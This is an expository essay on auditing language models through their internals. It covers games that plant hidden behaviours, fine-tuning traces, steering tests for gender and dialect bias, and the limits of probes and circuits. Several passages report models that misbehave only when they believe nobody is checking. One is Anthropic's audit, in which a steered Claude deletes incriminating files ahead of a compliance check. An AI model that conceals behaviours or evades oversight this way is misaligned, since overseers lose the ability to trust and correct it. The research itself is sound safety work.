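The quantity *I* measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has everything else. If the explanation and the ten decisions are enough to predict *Y* with certainty, *I* is zero and the tool can't help, however accurately it reads the activations. But the formula allows a gain of 5 points once *I* reaches 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, which is less than a hundredth of the information in a coin toss.

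The zero on the left means that extra information can't hurt the best possible predictor, which can ignore it. The AuditBench agent wasn't such a predictor, since honesty steering cut its success rate by 13 points.

Pando also included a simple program that had no access to the model's internals but was designed around the fact that every hidden rule was a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no tests. It collected trees that fitted the ten decisions and combined their votes on each new case. Using only those decisions and the known form of the rule, it scored 77.1% in the group with no explanation and 78.5% in the group with false ones, close to relevance patching, the best internal tool.

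Some of the poor results may be due to how Zhong and colleagues trained the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that Pando models trained only to answer yes or no had become worse at general conversation. They retrained 80 of these models with the same hidden rules but a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most of their general ability. This correlation doesn't prove that the damage had hidden the rule, but it is a reason not to dismiss the logit lens on Pando's evidence alone.

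Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. Auditors without internal tools did best on the models that most often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, which fits Pando's result for truthful explanations. Internal tools helped auditors identify a racial bias, but honesty steering made an age bias harder to identify.

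### Traces of narrow training

Planted behaviours may be easier for internal tools to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on many examples about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that such training affects a model's activations even on unrelated text (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

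They examined 33 models, including some trained on false facts about baking cakes. They ran each altered model and its original on 10,000 passages of web text, and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(original))

When Minder and colleagues translated these averages into words, "culinary" was near the top of the list for one of the cake models. The averages should have contained little about baking if fine-tuning had affected only how the model treated cakes. Adding the difference to that model's activations made it write about cakes when they asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

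They gave this information to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to the model. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The gap was wider for the finer details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its errors through a constant slight bias towards cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the altered model's hidden state that lay along *δ* with the original model's value. The altered model then became worse at predicting the cake documents and others like them. Two of the three model families they tested became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace came from overfitting, while the third gave no clear result. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind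 that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left few traces or none.

Finding some of these traces doesn't require reading activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and the method still produced words such as "kitten" and "furry".

One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training. In Minder and colleagues' tests, adding an equal amount made the traces too weak for the agent to identify the subject reliably. AuditBench's conversation models were also trained on as many ordinary conversations as altered ones, which may be one reason they were harder to audit than the models trained on documents.

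But Szablewski and colleagues found mixing in unrelated data much less dependable. They planted three harmless habits in small models: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. For each habit they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the habit harder to read in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

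Other changes to the training had larger effects. The oracles identified the habit an average of 41.1% of the time in models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained directly. The rate was 10.8% when they instead worked the habit into an existing stage of the original model's training, and 16.3% when they trained new models to imitate the outputs of models that already had a habit. No training method consistently made habits easiest to identify across different habits and base models.

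These models had the same habits and showed them about as often, so under a specification that mentioned the habits, they would be equally faulty or equally sound. But the oracles' success varied several-fold depending on how the habits were planted. A benchmark that plants behaviours in only one way therefore measures how well a tool works on that kind of training as much as how well it finds faults. The most successful readings also usually relied on comparing the model with the original, and an auditor of a commercial model may have no such original to use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that nobody planted.

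### What counts as a win

The auditor in these games doesn't know the planted behaviour, but the judge does. In AuditBench, the judge scores every run against a description of that behaviour, a sentence or two long. An agent might instead discover that Llama gave bad advice about medicines even before it was altered. That would be a more useful discovery than a planted fondness for inanimate objects, but the judge would score the run as a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the faults Llama already had, and they acknowledge this problem.

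The success rate also doesn't count false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and an agent can succeed even if nine of its ten predictions are wrong. Given an unaltered model, it would still have to make ten predictions. A regulator would have little use for an auditor who reported ten defects in every product, even if one of them was usually real.

The games also don't test whether an auditor can recognise a behaviour as a defect. One AuditBench model withholds information from users who might harm animals. An animal charity might well ask for that, while a pest-control firm would call it a fault. Another always flatters its users, but in a way described in the benchmark as "sensible and appropriate". The researchers had decided before the search began that these behaviours were unwanted. The agent's task was also to find something planted, so anything distinctive about the model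 was a candidate, whether or not anyone would mind it.

Some methods need an even more definite target. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test whether a model already has a behaviour by measuring how readily it learns to show it openly. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples, but let the training change only a small, randomly chosen fraction *p* of the adjustable weights. Then they compare the result with that of unrestricted training:

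*R* = (score after training a fraction *p*) / (score after training all)

A value near 1 means a little training was enough, which suggests the behaviour was already there. Kane and colleagues tried this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would check the answers. Ten prompting techniques had failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. When training was limited to 5% of the weights, four of the five models learned their own planted behaviour almost as fully as with unrestricted training, but learned the other models' behaviours much less well. The exception was a model that left tasks unfinished.

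The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the AuditBench model trained to express distrust of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed safety checks and urged the rapid release of powerful models, and the method still distinguished that model from an unaltered one. But the researchers knew which subject to write about. An auditor who has never thought of a behaviour can't write the examples the method needs for training.

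## What does internal inspection add for models with no planted behaviour?

When a company licenses a language model, nobody has planted a behaviour for its auditor to find, as far as anyone knows. Nobody can check the auditor's findings against a known answer, and there may be no earlier version of the model for comparison. Yet people who argue that auditors should see weights and activations mostly have these models in mind.

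Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. Passing many tests can't rule out a rare failure, and the results depend on which inputs the tester thinks to try.

Their strongest evidence concerns attacks. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for an input that makes the model fail. Without the weights, the auditor has to guess these effects or estimate them from many queries. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model. Training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language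 model's safety measures, which suggests that the harmful abilities were still there. Both methods use the internals to obtain an output, which somebody can then judge.

Casper and colleagues also hope that interpretability can provide evidence that a failure is *absent*. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users who mention their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But this result is unlikely. A competent model given "I'm a conservative" will probably keep that information in its activations, if only because the user might ask about it later, and the classifier would then succeed whether or not the model panders.

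*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more modest position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when auditors need more. It points out that querying a model is easy, works whatever the model's design, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Stronger access also carries a greater risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues had already suggested that developers could let auditors run analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or have them work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They also want auditors to have documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. These may matter more than the weights for identifying defects, since they can show what the developer intended.

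If developers can manage the security risk, the remaining question is how much the internals actually help. Evidence on this was thin in 2024.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested three interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers ran Google's Gemma-3-27B on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collected 30 answers to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours and investigated each one by editing the prompt and collecting new answers.

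In one case, a user asked Gemma to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to `max` − 1 and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of its 30 answers, typically as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

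The test questions came from these experiments. A second language model, the predictor, read the original conversation and a description of an edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept only clear cases, in which the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

The predictor had only the conversation in the baseline condition, and in the others it could also use one of three tools up to five times. Two of these, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, also appeared in the auditing games. The third, a natural-language autoencoder, writes a free-form description of an activation. The scores below give the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

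| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same with a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls made no difference, and neither did an overnight search by another Claude model for better prompts and settings.

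The tools did influence the predictors. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would do nothing. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but they explicitly described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered.

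In one example, true information misled Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. However, xqc is a famous streamer, and the tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. With the tool, Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without it, Opus had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting, and answered correctly.

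Planted behaviours often leave traces unrelated to the prompt, but the names that misled Gemma about `randomNum` were in the prompt itself. The predictor lacked the causal link between those names and the mistake.

This is good evidence against relying on these three tools to explain a particular answer. It is weaker evidence about internal inspection in general, because the researchers excluded methods that alter activations, which would have come close to performing the edit. They also knew the right answers only from behavioural experiments. Internal tools would be most valuable where such experiments are impossible, but it is hard to tell whether the tools work in those cases.

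Defenders of the tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for an auditor to test. The study checked this against four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that an auditor might get similar hypotheses just by describing the behaviour to a language model.

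### Varying gender inside a model

An auditor can also alter an activation and see how the output changes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses this method to test for bias in four simulated tasks: judging defendants, scoring credit, admitting students and answering medical questions.

For credit scoring, they give a language model the profiles of 1,000 loan applicants and record the probability it assigns to "bad" credit. The usual behavioural test states in the profile that the applicant is male or female and compares the results. Cyberey and colleagues instead leave the gender unknown and change it inside the model. They first find a steering vector *v* that runs from masculine to feminine, using sentences full of gendered language. They then replace each applicant's hidden state *h* with

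*h*′ = *h* − *ρu* + *λv*

Here *u* is the unit vector in the direction of *v*, and *ρ* measures how far *h* already lies from a neutral point along that direction. Subtracting *ρu* removes any hint of gender in the profile. The auditor then sets *λ* to a value from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine).

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, the first represents gender, and its neutral value is 0. Setting gender to neutral changes an applicant's state from (3, 5) to (0, 5). If *v* is (2, 0), the extreme settings then produce (−2, 5) and (2, 5). The second number, which might represent credit history, stays at 5 throughout.

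Cyberey and colleagues fit a straight line to the outputs at different values of *λ* and take its slope as the model's sensitivity to gender. An *invariance* requirement sets a small maximum for the size of the slope, and a *dependence* requirement sets a minimum. They suggest, for example, that an admissions model should be invariant to gender but depend on an applicant's qualifications.

A negative number in the table means the model rated women as bad credit risks less often than men. The columns on stated gender and names give differences in percentage points. The steering result is a slope, so its size is only roughly comparable with those differences.

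| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Steering, second vector | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −1.78 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 |

Llama seemed almost unbiased when the profile stated the applicant's gender but was quite sensitive to the steering vector. To check whether this sensitivity mattered for real inputs, Cyberey and colleagues removed the steering and gave the applicants first names, using American records of how many girls and boys receive each name. With names given almost exclusively to one sex, Llama's gender difference grew to 4.26 points. Fin-Llama3, a version adapted for finance, now favoured women, which steering had indicated but the stated-gender test had missed.

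Internal inspection revealed a dependence in Llama that the standard test had missed, and ordinary inputs confirmed it. But when the test also included names with up to a tenth of their bearers from the other sex, Llama's difference shrank to 1.26 points, which weakened the agreement. For Qwen, steering added little to what the standard test had already shown.

Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering had disturbed anything else. They measured how much of the variation in the output each financial fact explained, before and after changing gender. For the most influential facts, such as credit history and length of employment, steering changed that share by at most 0.01. Adding names changed it by as much as 0.07, so steering had the smaller side effect on this measure.

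The results for defendants are harder to interpret. The models decided whether to convict someone based on a single quotation, written in African American or mainstream white English. In Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the conviction rate differed by about 3 points between the dialects, but the steering slope was almost 20 towards convicting black defendants. With a vector built from other data, the slope fell to less than 5. When the prompts stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted white defendants more often than black defendants, by 6 to 15 points.

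Developers may have trained the models against open racial prejudice without removing subtler associations, which would explain the reversal. But a vector made from two dialects might also capture informality or social class. Cyberey and colleagues point out that their two steering vectors never indicated opposite directions of bias, whereas the behavioural tests often did. That shows consistency, but they didn't repeat the names check on this task, so the internal result has less support than the one for credit.

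### When is hidden dependence a defect?

Suppose a bank uses Llama to score loans and promises that stating an applicant's gender won't change the average score by more than one point. The model meets that requirement. If the bank promises the same for *any* detail that suggests gender, including a name, the model fails. If the bank promises that no representation of gender will influence a decision, the steering result could count as a violation regardless of the outputs.

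A practical reason for the strictest rule is that the bank may later add names or a personal statement to its forms, and a dependence that has done little harm could then start to affect decisions. Developers of aviation software remove dead code for much the same reason.

But steering can put a model into states that no applicant would produce. Cyberey and colleagues set the range of *λ* using texts about gender rather than loan applications, and acknowledge that this range may not represent the inputs in a real audit. If the bank's forms never contain enough information about gender to move the activations that far, the measured slope may exaggerate the risk. Even with names removed, though, a model can sometimes infer gender from other facts.

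Dependence on gender isn't always wrong, either. Cyberey and colleagues excluded questions from their medical task if the patient's sex could affect the correct answer. A doctor would want the model to consider sex when answering those questions. The same internal connection could therefore be a defect in a model that scores credit but necessary in one that diagnoses patients.

### What Anthropic read and altered in Claude

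Anthropic has performed similar experiments on its own models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in September 2025, describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The audit focused on *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. If a model behaves well only in scenarios that look staged, its test results won't show how it would behave in practice.

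Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's middle layers and used it to compare a version of the model from early in post-training with the final one. They looked for the features whose activity had increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. On one set of scenarios, the largest increase was in a feature they labelled "fake or suspicious content". Features for fictional and machine-generated text had also become more active.

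They then suppressed 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness, one at a time. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and the other four were steering vectors made from pairs of statements, such as one that the scenario was fictional and one that it was real. The table shows how the model behaved before and after.

| Scenarios | Unaltered answers that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed |
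|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 0–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model worked for a company where it had been sharing trade secrets with students. It learned from emails that a compliance check was coming and that incriminating files could be deleted during a maintenance period without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it deleted the files. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that the unaltered model refused partly because it recognised the test, even though it didn't say so.

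Suppressing ten randomly chosen features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions in the temptation scenarios, so interference alone doesn't seem to explain the results. But Anthropic adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect that didn't garble the answers, and acknowledges that the changes may have harmed the model's reasoning. It also couldn't rule out that a direction mixed evaluation awareness with something related to ethics. In an unaltered earlier version of the model, the activity of four of these features only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned.

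Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. It found this troubling because the tests might understate the risk of harm in real use, and it called for more realistic tests. It was reassured, however, that even the altered model misbehaved no more than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the temptation scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic found no sign of strategic deception, and suggested that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient.

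Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. According to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real life than in tests, or that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere, in which case the researchers had disabled a useful safeguard. The blogger thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which interpretation is right.

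Later cards have continued the practice. According to *Would this change your answer?*, in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses internal inspection to look for things the model hasn't put into words, including thoughts about how its answers will be graded. The paper notes that nobody can check these readings against a known answer, so Anthropic qualifies most of them.

All these audits are self-reported. Anthropic chose the scenarios, the directions and the strength of the changes, and outsiders can't repeat the work because they don't have the weights. To its credit, Anthropic published results that cast doubt on its own safety tests, but its audits still fall far short of the outside audits that Casper and colleagues proposed.

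### From internal finding to defect

Llama's sensitivity to gender is the closest example of an internal finding that turned out to be a defect. Calling it a defect depends on a requirement that gender shouldn't affect credit scores and on a test using names. Anyone could have run that test without the weights, but in this study the steering result prompted the researchers to try it. For Saul-7B, the requirement is just as clear and the internal effect is larger, but the behavioural tests contradict each other, so it is too early to say which group the model is biased against.

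In Claude's case, the internal finding mainly showed a weakness in the tests. The released model took no misaligned actions in the three sets of scenarios above, and nobody intended to deploy the altered version. To show a defect in Claude itself, an auditor would need a requirement that it behave equally well whether or not a situation looks staged, and evidence from pairs of scenarios that differ only in how realistic they seem.

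Diagnosing Gemma's mistake about `randomNum` required no internal evidence. The code showed that the answer was wrong, and renaming two parameters showed why. Other behaviours in the same study have equally clear causes, but it is not obvious whether they are malfunctions. For example, Gemma or Qwen turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and only the person who asked for the story could say whether that was a failure.

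## How sure can an auditor be of what an internal feature does?

Anthropic's researchers labelled one feature in their audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fake or suspicious content". Their conclusions from its activity depend partly on whether that label is right, and a label is only an interpretation of a pattern in the model's activations. The evidence for the label comes from which inputs activate the feature and how the model's outputs change when someone alters the feature.

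### Where labels come from

A sparse autoencoder often produces tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses a common procedure. A program collects the passages in which a feature is most active, and a language model reads them and writes a short explanation of the feature. To score the explanation, the program marks the words that activate the feature in some passages and marks other words in the rest. A language model then uses the explanation to try to identify the passages with the right words marked.

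The explanation of a feature can easily be too broad. One feature got the label "nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business". Its three strongest examples contained the names of an Economic Development Transportation Fund, an Economic Development Authority and an Economic Development Corporation. The label "names of development agencies" would fit these examples just as well, and an auditor might draw quite different conclusions from it.

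Editing a feature gives another kind of evidence. Researchers added one direction to a model's activations, and the model wrote about cakes in a joke about a barista. This gave them good reason to connect that direction with cakes.

Both kinds of evidence are behavioural. In the notation of the first section, *g* turns the input into an intermediate value *m*, and *h* turns *m* into the output. The passages that activate a feature show how *g* behaves, and an edit shows how *h* behaves. Unlike a black-box test, internal inspection lets an auditor test *g* and *h* separately and give *h* values that no ordinary input would produce, but the auditor still has to choose which inputs and edits to try.

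An auditor can establish some internal facts without considering behaviour, such as that a weight is 2000 or that no activation exceeded a limit. But "this feature represents gender" is a claim about what the feature responds to or affects. The accounts of function discussed earlier also refer to behaviour, either the behaviour that training selected or the behaviour the part contributes to now. So an auditor can label a feature without deciding whether the model's outputs are acceptable, but only by observing what some part of the model does.

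### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this sort of evidence on a machine that engineers already understand. Enthusiasts had photographed a processor from the family used in the Apple I and the Atari games console, and reconstructed it down to its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated this processor running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

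In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. Some of these stopped only Donkey Kong when removed, so one might call them Donkey Kong transistors.

Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game. Suppose one of them carries a 1 to the next column when the processor adds. If Donkey Kong has to do such a sum while it starts and the other games don't, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. Another game might need the same transistor, and Space Invaders might need it a minute later.

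Recordings of activity were misleading too. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel drawn on the screen. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they showed had no direct role in setting the brightness, and thought the match probably came from differences between stages of the game.

An auditor who removes part of a network and sees one behaviour stop may still not know what that part does. If removing an attention head stops a model translating letters but not summarising reports, the head might be a translation head, or it might copy names, which the letters contained and the reports didn't. The auditor could check by giving the model an English task that requires copying names. Jonas and Kording describe the same problem in a microprocessor and suggest a similar check, which is to have it repeat a single mathematical operation instead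 of running a whole game.

The 1,565 removals that changed nothing are just as easy to misread. Jonas and Kording tested only whether three games started, so many of those transistors may matter to other programs. In a neural network, removing a component may also have little effect on behaviour because a redundant pathway compensates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence of this "hydra effect".

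### Probes that learn random labels

Auditors often look for a property with a probe, a small program trained to predict the property from a network's activations. But a capable probe may learn to compute the property itself, even if the network does not. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a control for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word was. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it every time the word appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled a past-tense verb. Because these labels are random, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Here are the percentages of correct predictions.

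| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes did about equally well on real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on arbitrary labels. On another task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, that type of probe scored 92.3% with real labels and 93.0% with arbitrary ones.

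The control can also change which part of a network looks important. A linear probe predicted real parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But the gap between the probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones was larger for the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do well because it makes the identity of each word easier to read.

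Other researchers disagree with parts of this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control task, which makes that task unnaturally simple. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that had looked highly selective by other tests scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective. The paper therefore questions whether assigning a label at random guarantees that the activations contain no information about it. Activations that identify a word contain enough information for a probe to look up the word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be described given the activations.

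Even a perfect control wouldn't show that the model uses the information a probe detects. The classifier for users' politics had the same weakness, because it would succeed whether or not the model pandered to those users.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, 1,000 comparisons on pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

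*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a Google language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations had a nominally significant correlation with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe classified the sentences better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but it doesn't help when a result is far above chance and a random network does about as well.

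Heap and colleagues found a case like that. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared the originals with three kinds of random network. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word on entry. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random numbers for every word, so that "cat" had different numbers each time it appeared.

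For each autoencoder, the researchers labelled 100 features and scored the labels as described above. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to what guessing would produce. The gap between the scores for trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

This is probably because even a random network treats repeated words consistently. One feature in an untrained network was active on the word "trainers", and its strongest examples were about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. The language model's description of the feature included the concept "nouns denoting people who train others", but the feature had only picked out the word.

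Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something in trained models. They also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the random networks, most features responded to only one word or a few, whereas the later layers of the trained models had features that responded to a wider range. Some of those features also had accurate explanations. These are better evidence of something the model learned than a high average score, so an auditor can't safely rely on the average alone.

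*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. Suppose the auditor makes *B* copies and the real network's result beats all of them. If training made no difference, the chance of this would be

1/(*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, that is 1/21, or just under 5%. The test takes little enough compute to run on large models, because some kinds of randomisation, such as rotating the activations at one layer, need no retraining.

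### Several explanations for one small network

Even if a feature isn't an artefact of the probe or of random weights, and changing it changes the output, there may still be several incompatible explanations of what the network is doing.

Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden units,

*p* = *A* + *B*

*q* = ReLU(2(*A* + *B*) − 1)

and its output is 3*p* − 2*q*.

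| *A* and *B* | *p* | *q* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

To describe this in terms of logic gates, an auditor has to decide which values of *p* and *q* count as "on". If *p* is on at 1 or above, it is an OR gate, which is on when at least one input is 1. If *q* is on only at 3, it is an AND gate. The network then computes "*p* and not *q*". But the auditor could equally count *p* as on only at 2 and *q* as on at 1 or above. Then *p* is the AND gate, *q* is the OR gate, and the network computes "*q* and not *p*". Both explanations fit every activation and every output, but they differ on which unit detects that both inputs are 1.

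Researchers can decide between the two explanations with an intervention called an interchange. They run the network on one input but give a unit the value it has on another. For example, when one input is set to 1, *q* is 1. If we then give *p* the value 2, which it has when both inputs are 1, the output becomes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. If we count any output above 0.5 as a 1, the explanation with *p* as the OR gate correctly predicts a 1, since it counts *p* as on and *q* as off, while the rival explanation predicts a 0. The explanation with *p* as the OR gate also passes every other interchange of a single unit.

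Suppose the network also contains an exact copy of both units and sums the two results, still counting anything above 0.5 as a 1. If the auditor removes either pair, the other still gives all the right answers. Each pair is therefore a *circuit*, a part of the network that can reproduce the behaviour by itself. Interchanges can't show which pair the network really uses, because the explanation passes all of them for either pair. The sensible conclusion is that it uses both, but an auditor who had found only one pair would see no failed test suggesting that the other existed.

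Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that trained networks can be far more ambiguous. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also chose two logical formulas for XOR in advance and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both formulas passed the interchange tests perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

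In another of their networks, one circuit had 24 valid readings. One unit was a NAND gate (on unless both inputs are 1) in twelve of them and a NOR gate (on only if both are 0) in the other twelve. This is the same ambiguity as in the toy network, where the gate depends on the cut-off. Some readings differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of inputs that never occurs, so the totals exaggerate how many explanations an auditor needs to consider.

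Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, but using more than four gates made no clear further difference. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

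Nobody knows how far this applies to language models, which are much larger and use the same units for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might disappear at that scale, but argue that someone would have to show why.

### Which doubts the checks can answer

The checks so far answer different doubts, and none answers them all.

| Check | Doubt it can answer | Doubt that remains |
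|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Did the probe just memorise the answers? | Does the model use the information? |
| Randomised networks | Would an untrained network give the same result? | What does the feature do in this one? |
| Interventions | Does changing the feature alter the output as predicted? | Could another part do the same job? |
| Predictions about new inputs | Does the label fit more than the examples behind it? | Would a rival explanation predict the same? |

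Testing predictions about new cases is probably the most useful check in practice, because an auditor usually wants to know how a model will behave beyond the cases already examined. Current tools don't always pass this check. For instance, three tools that researchers tried on Gemma did not improve predictions of how edits to a prompt would change the model's answers.

Some philosophers want more from an explanation than good predictions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate states *s*ᵢ closely match the model's activations *x*ᵢ at each layer *i*. A table listing the four answers to XOR is behaviourally faithful, but it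 is not explanatorily faithful because nothing in it corresponds to *p* or *q*.

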